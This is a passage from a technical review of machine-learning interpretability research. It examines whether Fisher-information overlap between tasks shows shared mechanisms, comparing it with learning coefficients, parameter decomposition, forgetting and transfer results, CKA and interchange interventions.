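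Bushnaq and colleagues found the standard definition unsuitable for studying mechanisms because two networks can have the same average loss while computing different functions, trained networks are often not at a minimum of the loss, and approximate degeneracy disappears in the limit of small ε. They propose measuring the loss as the distance from the trained network's own outputs, as in the table, and keeping ε finite. For example, if the loss is c²w² + w⁴ with a small c, the weight counts as ½ at large ε, where the w⁴ term dominates, and as 1 at very small ε. How to choose ε is an open problem.

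Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt the measure to individual parts of a network and particular kinds of data. To get the coefficient for one attention head on computer code, they vary only that head's weights and measure the loss only on code. They estimate it by sampling weight settings near the trained one and averaging the rise in loss.

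They applied this to small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward blocks. During training, the curves for individual heads fell into clusters that matched what the heads did, such as attending to the previous token or memorising common phrases. Two of the heads were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text. At the end of training, these two had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Removing that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters, which supported the difference.

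It's less clear how much of this required the new measure. Its final ranking of the heads was similar to the ranking by the trace of the Hessian, an ordinary second-order measure, and very close to the ranking by one kind of ablation. Wang and colleagues found the Hessian curves less stable and harder to read, but they computed the Fisher trace only for the whole model. They can't check the accuracy of their estimates in transformers because nobody knows the true values, though they have some confidence in the ranking. They also had to follow the heads through training because the final values didn't reliably separate the clusters.

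The estimates can also bring back the gain problem. Sampling needs a term that holds the weights near their trained values, and this term makes weights with little curvature count for less. If this term is as strong as a Fisher entry of 0.01, the estimated number of effective weights in the OR gate is 1.95 at a gain of 4 and 0.62 at a gain of 20. The exact number is 2 at both gains.

If the same head has a high coefficient on two datasets, both tasks constrain its weights, but the head may do different things for each. Fisher overlap has the same weakness. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) compares inputs more directly, by changing the weights at random and measuring whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together. For very small, evenly spread changes, the covariance of the two losses is proportional to the inner product of their gradients, so it keeps the sign that Fisher alignment discards.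 Larger changes can also reveal the square, and they can reveal the backup if they exceed its margin. A high covariance still shows only that the two losses are sensitive to the same weight changes, which can happen without a shared computation.

### Removing the degeneracy from the description

Bushnaq and colleagues propose an "interaction basis", which aims to describe the network without its degenerate directions rather than count them. In each layer, it drops the directions in which the activations don't vary and those that don't influence the output, then rotates what remains so that each direction affects as few directions in the next layer as possible. This deals with dependent activations and dependent gradients, but not with synchronised ReLUs.

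Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a version that extends only one layer ahead. They compared it with principal component analysis, which chooses directions by how much the activations vary. Across five small transformers trained on modular addition, the new basis contained three irrelevant features in the middle layer, versus about 14 for principal components, but its features weren't consistently easier to interpret.

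The method did better on simple image classifiers, where it isolated a single direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles. When the researchers corrected this direction to match the true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had understood what the direction represented. On the language model GPT2-small, they could interpret the first four directions, which tracked position in the text, but found the rest no clearer than principal components. They concluded that the method in its current form doesn't work for large language models.

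### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be scattered over several layers, but together they form one vector in weight space. Removing that vector changes the output on inputs that require the fact, but should make no difference on other inputs.

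Attribution-based parameter decomposition recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including one that computed more functions than it had neurons. However, it identifies the components needed for an input by multiplying gradients by the components, so it can miss a component for the same reasons the Fisher can.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradients with ablation. It defines a component's importance on an input as how much removing the component changes the output. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict this importance, and training then shrinks the components predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. The method worked on all the earlier toy models and on two harder ones on which its predecessor had failed. It should also handle the confident OR gate correctly, because deleting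 a weight there has a large effect even when the gradient is small.

Random removal can miss redundancy, though. Suppose ten identical parts each compute x and the network outputs the largest result. The network can lose any nine parts without changing its output, but not all ten. If the method wrongly labels all ten unimportant and shrinks each by an independent random factor between 0 and 1, the largest result still averages 0.91x, so the error is small. An adversary choosing the factors would expose the mistake by setting them all to zero, which reduces the output to zero.

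*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq and colleagues, decomposes the four-layer language model mentioned earlier, and its main addition is such an adversary. Previous applications of the random method had not measured whether the worst choice of removals would change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found that components in the attention layers usually span several heads, and they changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing components by hand. Of these papers, this one tests the approach furthest, but its model is thousands of times smaller than the largest ones in use.

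A decomposition would allow a more detailed comparison of two tasks than Fisher overlap does. One could list the components that each input needs and check whether the same combinations recur in both tasks. This would distinguish the two tasks described earlier that use the same four weights in different pairs. However, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calling the components the network's true mechanisms assumes that networks outside toy settings have such mechanisms.

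The method can still miss the backup. With a = 1.0x and b = 0.9x, it can mark a as important and remove b on every input without changing the output. The component for b then never counts as important, so two tasks with the same backup would still appear to have nothing in common. Finding the backup requires deleting a first and seeing what takes its place.

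## What Fisher overlap predicts about forgetting and transfer

Fisher overlap should predict forgetting, even if it misses something about mechanisms, because a network forgets one task when training on another changes weights that the first task's outputs are sensitive to.

### Why overlap should predict interference

Suppose a network has learned task A, and training on task B then moves its weights by δ. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that if the predictions on A matched the labels beforehand, the rise in A's loss (the usual −log p) is exactly the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions. For a small δ, the quadratic formula for that divergence gives

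damage to A ≈ ½ δᵀF_A δ

This formula contains the sensitivity of A's outputs and the movement of the weights. It has no term for what the weights compute.

Task B's Fisher enters through δ. A single training step on one example from B moves the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient on that example and η is the learning rate. Averaged over B's examples, the damage is

½ η² E[gᵀF_A g] = ½ η² ⟨F_A, F_B⟩

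The inner product on the right is the numerator of Fisher alignment, so before normalisation, Fisher alignment is proportional to the average damage that one step on B does to A. The empirical Fisher is the right choice for F_B here because training uses the dataset's labels. Both matrices should be computed at the network's weights just before training on B. Fisher overlap has no such exact interpretation, but if the full overlap is zero, a step on B does no damage to A, to second order.

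The forecast becomes less accurate over a long training run. Steps in the same direction add up and steps in opposite directions cancel, but F_B doesn't distinguish these cases because it discards the gradient's sign. Dividing by the size of the matrices also removes information about how large the damage is. Moving the weights far can also cause damage that the Fisher at the starting point doesn't predict, as in the confident OR gate.

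Even if Fisher overlap predicted interference perfectly, that wouldn't establish a shared mechanism. In the logistic unit whose inputs stand for smoke and heat in one context and for a knock and a bark in the other, the overlap is high and correctly predicts interference. If training lowers w₁ so that the unit ignores a faulty smoke detector, the unit will also stop responding to knocks. But the two contexts share only an adder. In the network with two copies of the OR unit, the overlap is zero and correctly predicts no interference, because retraining one copy doesn't change the other, even though both run the same algorithm. High overlap may still be some evidence of a shared mechanism if unrelated tasks rarely produce it, but success at predicting interference doesn't strengthen that evidence.

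*Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) explicitly separates the two claims. At the gradient level, it attributes forgetting to training steps that help one task and hurt another. At the structural level, it attributes forgetting to mechanisms that the network hasn't kept separate, so that one mechanism's sensitivity spreads to weights belonging to another and creates spurious overlap. On this view, a high overlap score could mean that two mechanisms are interfering with each other, rather than that both tasks share one mechanism.

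### Testing the forecast

*MixSD* (2026) comes close to a direct test on language models. It trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights on new facts, using either ordinary fine-tuning or a method in which the model learns partly from its own outputs. For about 40 saved checkpoints per model size, it measured how strongly the weight changes concentrated on weights with high diagonal empirical Fisher entries in the original model. This concentration correlated with the loss of old abilities at 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57 for the three model sizes, while the overall size of the weight change correlated with it at only 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10.

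This is good evidence for the formula, although the formula also implies that doubling δ quadruples the damage. The size of δ probably mattered little here because the two training methods often moved the weights about equally far. The methods also caused different amounts of forgetting, so other differences between them may account for part of the correlation.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) applies the same idea to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It calculates the average curvature of the pretraining tasks along the gradient of a new task. This was 0.02 in a large model, which kept its old skills, and 0.16 in a small one, which forgot them. The difference is in the predicted direction, but two networks are a very small sample, and raw curvature depends on how each network's weights are scaled.

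The elastic penalty tests the formula by intervention. If the damage is ½ δᵀF_A δ, penalising that quantity should prevent it. Li and colleagues report that a diagonal Fisher penalty worked significantly better on three image benchmarks than a penalty that treats all weights alike, although elsewhere they describe the same baseline as having no penalty. They tested only settings where the task's identity is known, because the elastic penalty had performed poorly in others.

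When a network receives no context signal indicating the task, some damage may be unavoidable. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* shows that the lowest loss the network can reach, averaged over the tasks, equals the information the task's identity carries about the label once the input is known. For OR and NOR, this minimum is 0.69 per input, the same as for a coin flip. For OR and AND, which disagree on half of their inputs, it is 0.35. With a context signal, it is zero for both pairs. The Fisher overlap is high either way, as the earlier examples showed.

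### Weights that move and weights that matter

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measured overlap using a quantity related to the Fisher. During training on each task, they multiplied each weight's gradient by the change in that weight and added up the products. The negative of this sum is the weight's importance, meaning how much its changes reduced the loss. Their method, called consolidation, then penalises later changes to important weights.

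"Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence" trained a network with two hidden layers of 2,000 units on ten permuted versions of MNIST in sequence. In the first layer, the weights' importances for different tasks were uncorrelated, as expected, since each task shuffles the pixels differently. In the second layer, the importances became more correlated as the network learned more tasks without consolidation, and the network forgot the earlier tasks. With consolidation, no strong correlations appeared, and the network did only slightly worse than one trained on all the tasks at once.

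Zenke and colleagues think the correlation probably causes forgetting, and that its absence is consistent with new tasks using different weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had interpreted overlap in their network's late layers almost the opposite way, as a sign that the tasks reuse the same representations. Overlap can accompany either reuse or overwriting, so the scores alone don't establish either interpretation.

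The drop in correlation under consolidation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a weight w contributes ½(w − 1)² to the loss on two tasks. Learning the first task moves w from 0 to 1 and gives it an importance of ½. When training on the second task begins, w is already at its best value, so it doesn't move and its importance is zero, even though both tasks are equally sensitive to it. Consolidation holds important weights in place, which lowers their measured importance for later tasks almost automatically, even though those tasks may still depend on them.

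Zenke and colleagues show that, for a quadratic loss, their measure is proportional to the curvature when averaged over random starting points. But a network that has just learned a related task doesn't start from a random point. Their experiment supports a link between forgetting and repeated changes to the same weights, but it doesn't test whether those weights serve the same function in each task, or whether the tasks stop sharing weights under consolidation.

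### Arithmetic and language in BERT

Sharma, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency*, tried to explain forgetting by overlap in BERT, an early language model. They trained it further on arithmetic and compared its scores on nine standard language tasks:

| Language task | Original BERT | After arithmetic | Compared by Fisher? |
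|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.59 | 0.08 | Yes |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 0.89 | 0.80 | No |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 83.9% | 32.7% | No |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 90.6% | 50.5% | No |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90.6% | 70.5% | No |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 86.8% | 70.3% | Yes |
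| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 65.3% | 47.3% | Yes |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 91.6% | 88.1% | No |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 56.3% | 56.3% | No |

The scores for CoLA and STS-B are correlations, and the others are accuracies. To find out why scores fell more on some tasks than on others, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of BERT on arithmetic, CoLA, MRPC and RTE, and computed a diagonal Fisher for each copy. They took the 800 weights to which arithmetic was most sensitive and examined how sensitive the three language tasks were to the same weights. They conclude that scores on these tasks fell most because the tasks rely on the same weights as arithmetic.

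The comparison doesn't support that conclusion well. The interference formula requires a language task's Fisher at the weights the network had before it learned arithmetic, but these Fishers came from four networks whose weights had already moved in different directions. All four started as copies of the same BERT, so their weights probably still correspond to one another, but their sensitivities may have changed.

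The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. The Fisher comparison leaves out MNLI and QNLI, which lost 51 and 40 percentage points, far more than MRPC and RTE, which lost 16 and 18. Sharma and colleagues also write that WNLI was the least sensitive to the shared weights, but their plots don't include it. With only three tasks, all of which got worse, we can't tell whether more overlap goes with more forgetting.

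The size of a drop also depends on how far the score was above chance before the arithmetic training. After that training, the model did no better than guessing on MNLI, which has three possible answers, or on QNLI and RTE, which have two. RTE lost fewer points than MNLI mainly because its score started lower. The WNLI score was already close to chance, which is probably why it didn't change.

Sharma and colleagues' remedy provides better evidence. They computed the Fisher information of the original BERT on ordinary text and used it in an elastic penalty while the model learned arithmetic. The model then scored 0.58 on CoLA and 84.1% on MNLI, about as high as before any arithmetic training. Its arithmetic accuracy reached 98.0%, compared with 95.7% without the penalty. They didn't try a penalty that treats all weights alike, so it isn't clear how much the Fisher information contributed.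 But the result suggests that ordinary arithmetic training had overwritten weights needed for language tasks, and that this was avoidable. It gives no reason to think that BERT uses the same procedure to judge grammar and subtract numbers.

### Predicting which tasks help each other

Transfer is harder to predict than forgetting because training on one task can help or harm another. To first order, a gradient step on task B with learning rate η changes task A's loss by −η times the inner product of the two tasks' average loss gradients. The step helps A when this product is positive and harms A when it is negative. The Fisher discards that sign, so any success Fisher overlap has at predicting transfer has to come from something else, such as a tendency of similar tasks to have compatible labels.

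Achille and colleagues tested Task2Vec on 1,460 image tasks, including telling apart species within one biological order, such as rodents, and identifying attributes of clothes. For the species tasks, Task2Vec distances largely followed the taxonomic tree. The match was imperfect, partly because closely related species can require very different features to tell apart. However, average activations produced similar clusters for these tasks, so the taxonomy result may mostly reflect that pictures of related animals look alike.

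The clothing tasks are more informative because, in one dataset, they all use the same pictures and differ only in their labels. Average activations therefore put them all in one cluster, while Task2Vec separated them sensibly, with "jeans" close to "denim" and "ripped". The Fisher evidently reflected which features matter for a label, as well as what is in the pictures.

This setting is about as favourable as possible for inferring shared mechanisms from shared sensitivity. Every task uses the same frozen filters on the same images, so a filter that matters to both "jeans" and "denim" has the same activations for both. Shared sensitivity therefore does imply that the two classifiers rely on the output of a common computation, but only because Achille and colleagues froze the filters. In a network that trains all its weights on tasks with different inputs, the same score wouldn't justify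 that conclusion.

They also used the distances to choose among networks already specialised in various tasks. The table gives the increase in error over the best available choice, where lower is better:

| How to choose the network | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.5% | 112.5% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | 30.2% | 75.7% |
| Smallest symmetric Task2Vec distance | 42.5% | 40.3% |
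| Smallest asymmetric Task2Vec distance | 10.0% | 29.2% |

On the species tasks, choosing the network trained on the most similar task worked worse than always choosing the ImageNet network. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on a very similar task may have learned something too simple to transfer well. The asymmetric distance, which favours complex source tasks, did much better. Transfer therefore depended on both similarity and how much the network had learned from the source task.

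The results also depended on which network was used to compute the Fishers. On the species tasks, the asymmetric distance led to an increase of 10.0% with a ResNet, 10.6% with a DenseNet and 38.0% with VGG-13, an older design. The distances therefore describe how tasks relate within a particular network rather than a fixed property of the tasks.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with BERT on 22 text datasets. They used Task2Vec similarity to rank the datasets BERT could train on first to do better on another. This ranking beat simply preferring larger datasets, a fairly strong baseline because larger datasets tend to help more. Replacing the Fisher with Adam's running average of squared gradients worked even better. Together with the image results, this makes a good case for using Fisher similarity to narrow down a list of source tasks. But training on one task can help with another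 for many reasons, such as shared vocabulary, so successful transfer doesn't show that the two tasks share a mechanism.

### Recognising a task from 32 examples

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* uses the 32-example similarity score described earlier to detect when the task changes in a continuous stream of training data. Three datasets about whether one text implies another scored fairly high against one another. Among four sentiment datasets, the Yelp and Amazon reviews were especially close, probably because both use star ratings.

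The method adds small sets of trainable weights to the model and, for each batch, reuses a set, expands it or creates a new one. These changes didn't always follow the boundaries between datasets. When Amazon reviews arrived, the method kept training the set it had created for Yelp, and it expanded one set in the middle of a film-review dataset as the data varied.

With these decisions, the language model Llama-3.1-8B averaged 76.0% accuracy after a sequence of 15 tasks, compared with 65.9% when a single set of extra weights was trained throughout. The best competing method that didn't replay old examples reached 74.2%, even though it was given the task boundaries. On the smaller T5-large, the new method reached 68.3%, below the 70.0% of the best such competitor.

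The method recognises related data, but only half of its similarity score comes from gradients. The other half comes from activations, which might be enough on their own to match Yelp and Amazon reviews because the two contain similar language. The shared weights aren't independent evidence of a shared mechanism either, because the method assigns both datasets to the same weights once it scores them as similar.

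### Near-total overlap in a multimodal network

*High-Modality Multimodal Transformer* (2022) reports some of the highest overlap in the literature. Its network handles text, audio, video, hospital records and other data with largely the same weights. A shared encoder processes each kind of input separately, shared layers then combine the inputs in pairs, and each task has its own final classifier. More than 92% of the neurons in the encoder were involved in at least three of four tasks, compared with 10% in the layers that combine inputs. Training the encoder also did the most harm to other tasks, which fits the prediction that more overlap leads to more interference.

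The 92% is weak evidence that the tasks share anything specific. If each task involved a random 88% of the encoder's neurons, about 93% of the neurons would be involved in at least three of the four tasks. In the combining layers, a random 32% per task would produce the observed 10%. Both figures are therefore what one would expect if each task needs most of the encoder and about a third of the combining layers, and the overlap between tasks is no greater than chance.

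The benefits of transfer were also modest. Training first on three other tasks raised accuracy at detecting humour from 63.1% to 64.7%, and accuracy on three other target tasks by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Splitting the shared weights into nine groups, according to which inputs transferred well to each other, raised average performance from 68.4 to 71.2. This may mean the tasks had been competing for the same weights, although the split network also had four times as many weights.

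### Directions that many inputs use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest support for a link between the Fisher and mechanisms. They computed a single K-FAC approximation of the Fisher rather than comparing two tasks. They used the open language model OLMo-2 7B and about 20 million tokens of varied text, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. They then split the model's feed-forward weight matrices into components and ranked these by curvature.

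Merullo and colleagues' argument depends on averaging sensitivity across inputs. Suppose one component has a sensitivity of 100 on a single memorised passage and zero on 999 other inputs, while another has a sensitivity of 1 on all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1, so the component that serves every input ranks higher. They call high-curvature directions of this kind "shared mechanisms", and expect components that serve only a few inputs to be at the low-curvature end.

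To test this, they edited three late layers, keeping the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleting the rest. The original model could recite nearly all of a set of memorised training passages word for word. The edited model recited 3.4% of them, and 16.1% of a separate set of historical quotations. Its predictions on ordinary text got somewhat worse, with perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, rising from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities survived to very different degrees:

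| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The damage to arithmetic could be very specific. In one word problem, the edited model produced exactly the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy hardly fell on common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% on a rare kind, the names of companies' chief executives.

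This evidence is much stronger than a correlation between two sensitivity scores, because Merullo and colleagues removed parts of the network and the damage followed the pattern their account predicts. Activations in the original network also fit that pattern. Memorised text activated the low-curvature components more strongly than ordinary text did, and the high-curvature components less strongly. These results make it plausible that high-curvature directions contain mechanisms the network uses for many inputs.

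It is less clear that the inputs use this machinery in the same way. A component can have high curvature because it performs one operation for every input, or because many different operations pass through it. K-FAC also gives high curvature to any direction in which activations are large on nearly all inputs, even if those activations hardly vary. The experiment removed thousands of low-curvature components together and left the high-curvature ones in place, so it couldn't distinguish these possibilities.

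Most of the reduction in recitation did not require the Fisher. Merullo and colleagues also used singular value decomposition, which needs no data, to rank the components of the weight matrices by strength, and then deleted the weakest. In the 7B model, this reduced recitation to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with slightly better perplexity. The Fisher-based edit had a clear advantage on quotations in a smaller model, where it reduced recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition, and in an image classifier, where it recovered more of the correct labels.

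A general mechanism can have low average curvature because the model rarely uses it, as would be the case for a precise addition procedure used on one input in a thousand. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about why arithmetic depends on low-curvature components. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them with a sophisticated but rarely used procedure. Deleting those components a few at a time would help distinguish these explanations, since losing a memorised sum should affect only that sum, while losing part of a general procedure should disrupt many sums in a similar way.

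## Comparison with activations

Comparing activations is the direct way to find out whether two tasks share a representation. Researchers often do this with a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

### What CKA measures

CKA compares two layers on the same inputs. The layers can belong to two different networks, or to one network before and after further training. For each layer, put the activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's average. With A and B as the two tables,

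CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs with similar activations in one layer also have similar activations in the other. Rotating a layer's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change the score (see the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, 2025).

CKA can therefore detect a computation that a network implements twice. In the network with two copies of the OR unit, the Fisher overlap between the two tasks is 0, but the CKA between the copies is 1 because their activations are identical on every input.

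Two layers can also get a high score despite a difference that matters. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, one ten times as large as the other, and a task depends only on the smaller one. Deleting the smaller one ruins performance on the task, yet the CKA between the original layer and the damaged one is 0.99995. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes similar results in real networks. In tests on BERT and an image classifier, CKA stayed high even after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent.

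A low CKA score can be just as misleading. In a layer of two uncorrelated ReLU activations of equal size, multiplying one activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but the CKA between the old and new versions of the layer is 0.71. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) similarly found that some mappings from one network's activations into another's preserved performance well but lowered CKA considerably.

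*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) avoids this dependence on coordinates by comparing predictions. For each of ten language models, Picozzi measured how far apart the next-token distributions were for many pairs of contexts, then checked whether the models ranked the pairs similarly. The average rank correlation between models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for middle-layer activations. However, this measure uses only outputs, so two models that made the same predictions with different algorithms would have a correlation of 1.

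CKA also requires the same inputs for both tasks, so it can't compare arithmetic problems with film reviews, which have no matching rows. Sweeney avoids this requirement by using the cosine between the two tasks' average activation products, E[aaᵀ]. We call this cosine activation similarity.

### Why the Fisher and activations can disagree

A linear layer computes z = Wa from its incoming activations a. If the weights change by a small amount dW, z changes by dW a, and the loss changes by eᵀ dW a, where e is the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The gradient for the weights is therefore

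∂L/∂W = e aᵀ

Each entry of a layer's weight gradient is one incoming activation times one backpropagated error. The activations depend on what the earlier layers compute, while the errors depend on how the output responds to this layer and on the label used in the loss. If a classifier's final layer gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, and the label is "cat", the error is (−0.3, 0.3). If the label were "dog", the activations would be the same but the error would be (0.7, −0.7).

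The Fisher averages products of these gradients, so it mixes the two ingredients. For the output layer, Sweeney separates them again:

Fisher alignment = activation similarity × error similarity × coupling

Error similarity is the cosine between the two tasks' averages of eeᵀ. The coupling term accounts for certain activations tending to occur with certain errors. Sweeney defines it as whatever number makes the equation exact, so the equation holds by definition, and the empirical question is how far the term is from 1.

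In the OR/AND unit, both contexts have the same inputs and a single output, so activation similarity and error similarity are both 1. The full Fisher alignment is 0.90, and the coupling term accounts for all of the shortfall from 1. The shortfall arises because, when both inputs are on, the AND unit's output is still somewhat uncertain but the OR unit's is not. In the four-weight example where K-FAC failed, the coupling is 0.

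The coupling can also be far from 1 in real networks. Sweeney fine-tuned five copies of the image classifier ViT-B/16 on each of four datasets, with a different random seed for each copy. Between copies trained on the same dataset, the average coupling was 0.91 for photos of pets but only 0.26 for CIFAR-100, a collection of photos in 100 classes.

### Shared activations with no Fisher alignment

Sweeney proves that no score based only on activations can determine the output layer's Fisher alignment. In the proof's example, one network supplies the same activations for two tasks on the same photos. Task a chooses among labels 1 to 5 and task b among labels 6 to 10, and each task gives the other's labels zero probability. Task a's errors are therefore zero for labels 6 to 10, and task b's are zero for labels 1 to 5. The product eᵀe′ of an error vector from each task is then always zero, so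 the output layer's Fisher alignment is 0 even though the activations are identical.

The zero comes from the wiring. Every label has its own output weights, so the tasks use different weights in the last layer even if they share everything before it. Fisher alignment also falls gradually as tasks have fewer labels in common. Sweeney kept a small network's activations fixed and varied the share of labels that two artificial tasks had in common:

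| Labels in common | CKA | Error similarity | Fisher alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Two tasks can both make use of shared activations even when their score in the output layer is low. In another experiment, Sweeney trained an image classifier on 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes, froze everything below the output layer, and trained a new output layer on 50 classes. When the new classes were the same as the old ones, accuracy was 60.8%. When none were the same, error similarity was 0, but accuracy was still 49.5%, compared with 2% for guessing. The frozen layers had evidently learned features that were useful for both sets of classes.

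On the ViT-B/16 copies, CKA had a Pearson correlation of only 0.43 with the exact Fisher alignment of the output layer. Multiplying CKA by error similarity raised this to 0.79, so error similarity captures much of what CKA misses. But both copies in every pair were trained on the same dataset, so the 0.43 reflects differences between training runs and gives little indication of how closely CKA tracks Fisher alignment when the two copies are trained on different tasks.

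Sweeney compared 700 text tasks on Llama-3.1-8B and found a rank correlation of 0.53 between activation similarity and estimated Fisher alignment across all pairs. For 121 of the tasks, a near neighbour had similar activations but low Fisher alignment, while the reverse happened for only 11. One pair had an activation similarity of 0.90 and a Fisher alignment of 0.09.

### When only the answer words change

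To compare so many tasks, Sweeney uses an estimator called FisherSketch. For each example, it adds up the activations twice and the errors twice, giving each term a random sign, and multiplies the four sums. It does this with 4,096 sets of random signs and averages each product over the task's examples, which gives a list of 4,096 numbers. The cosine between two tasks' lists estimates their Fisher alignment without storing a gradient or a Fisher matrix. On ViT-B/16, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the exact values.

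Sweeney then tested FisherSketch in a setting where activations carry no information about the difference between tasks. Llama-3.1-8B received a passage and a question, followed by "The answer is". The correct continuation came from one of six pairs of words, such as "Yes" and "No" or "True" and "False". Since the answer comes after the prompt, the activations that produce it are identical for all six pairs.

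Sweeney fine-tuned the model on each pair and measured how much this reduced the loss on the others. The task was to predict, for each target pair, which of the other five would be best to train on first. Activation similarity was constant, so it could do no better than chance (20%). FisherSketch was correct 66.7% of the time, and error similarity alone was correct 72.2% of the time.

The Fisher is clearly better than activations at predicting transfer, but not at identifying shared mechanisms. Whether the answers are "Yes"/"No" or "True"/"False", the unmodified model processes the passage and the question identically until the output layer. Yet on one of the three datasets, the error similarity between these answer pairs was 0.00. Taking that as a sign of separate mechanisms would be wrong for nearly the whole network, while the constant activation similarity correctly reflects the shared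 processing.

One of the six pairs swapped the usual meanings, so that "No" meant true and "Yes" meant false. Its error similarity with the ordinary "Yes"/"No" pair was 0.91, even though the two require opposite answers to every question. As this high similarity predicted, training on the swapped pair lowered the loss on the ordinary one. When "Yes" was the right answer under the ordinary meanings, training raised its probability from about 5% to about 30%, but the model gave "No" about 60%. The loss fell because the choice of vocabulary transferred, and the model learned to answer with one of those two words.

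The Fisher's advantage disappeared when the inputs differed too. Across 100 kinds of text, FisherSketch picked the best of 24 candidate sources 45.7% of the time, and activation similarity did so 46.3% of the time. In the internal layers of ViT-B/16, on tasks with different sets of labels, CKA had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with transfer after fine-tuning. The best Fisher-based score had a correlation of 0.32, and the correlation for plain Fisher alignment was slightly below zero. Claims about shared mechanisms mostly concern internal layers, so these results don't support replacing activations with the Fisher.

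### Activations and forgetting

Forgetting depends on the same product of activations and errors. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) analyses a network that learns a second task by changing only its output layer. A training step on an example from the second task changes the output on an input from the first by an amount proportional to aᵀa′, the overlap of the two inputs' activations, times the error on the second-task example. If the activations don't overlap, the step doesn't affect the first task. Overlap doesn't always cause forgetting, because the effect also depends on the errors. For example, training for longer on the first task's own data involves a large overlap but causes no forgetting.

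Ramasesh and colleagues also used CKA to compare each layer's activations before and after training on a second task. The early layers stayed much the same, and the late layers changed most. Resetting the late layers to their earlier weights restored much of the accuracy on the first task, which is evidence that changes in those layers caused the forgetting. The elastic penalty worked by keeping the late layers' activations more stable.

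That result partly supports the claim by Kirkpatrick and colleagues that their penalty enables tasks to share representations. The first task's representation survives training on the second, but the result doesn't establish that the second task uses that representation.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Interchange interventions test how a network uses its activations. A language model should continue "The man near the cabinet" with "is" and "The men near the cabinet" with "are". If we copy part of the activations from the plural sentence into the singular one and the model switches to "are", that part controls the choice of verb. Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

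The relevant information may be spread over many units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore introduced distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap. For a single direction r of length one, the swap replaces the activation b of the base sentence with

b + (s·r − b·r) r

where s is the activation of the source sentence. Only the component along r changes. The network's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts r until the swaps produce the desired answers. With more directions, the method swaps a whole subspace.

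A learned subspace needs testing on new examples. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for a subspace that holds the carry digit when two versions of a language model add four-digit numbers. The search selected about half of the 4,096 dimensions in the residual stream, but on held-out problems, swapping activations in that subspace produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The carry may be stored elsewhere or in another form, or the search may have failed.

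To compare two tasks, researchers learn the subspace on task A and test it on task B without further training. This test is much stricter than measuring the angles between subspaces. Mechanistic Validity's *E10 — Cross-Task Overlap*, part of a guide to testing claims about mechanisms, notes that two subspaces can overlap geometrically but encode different information, in which case the swaps won't transfer.

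### One task's subspace tested on another

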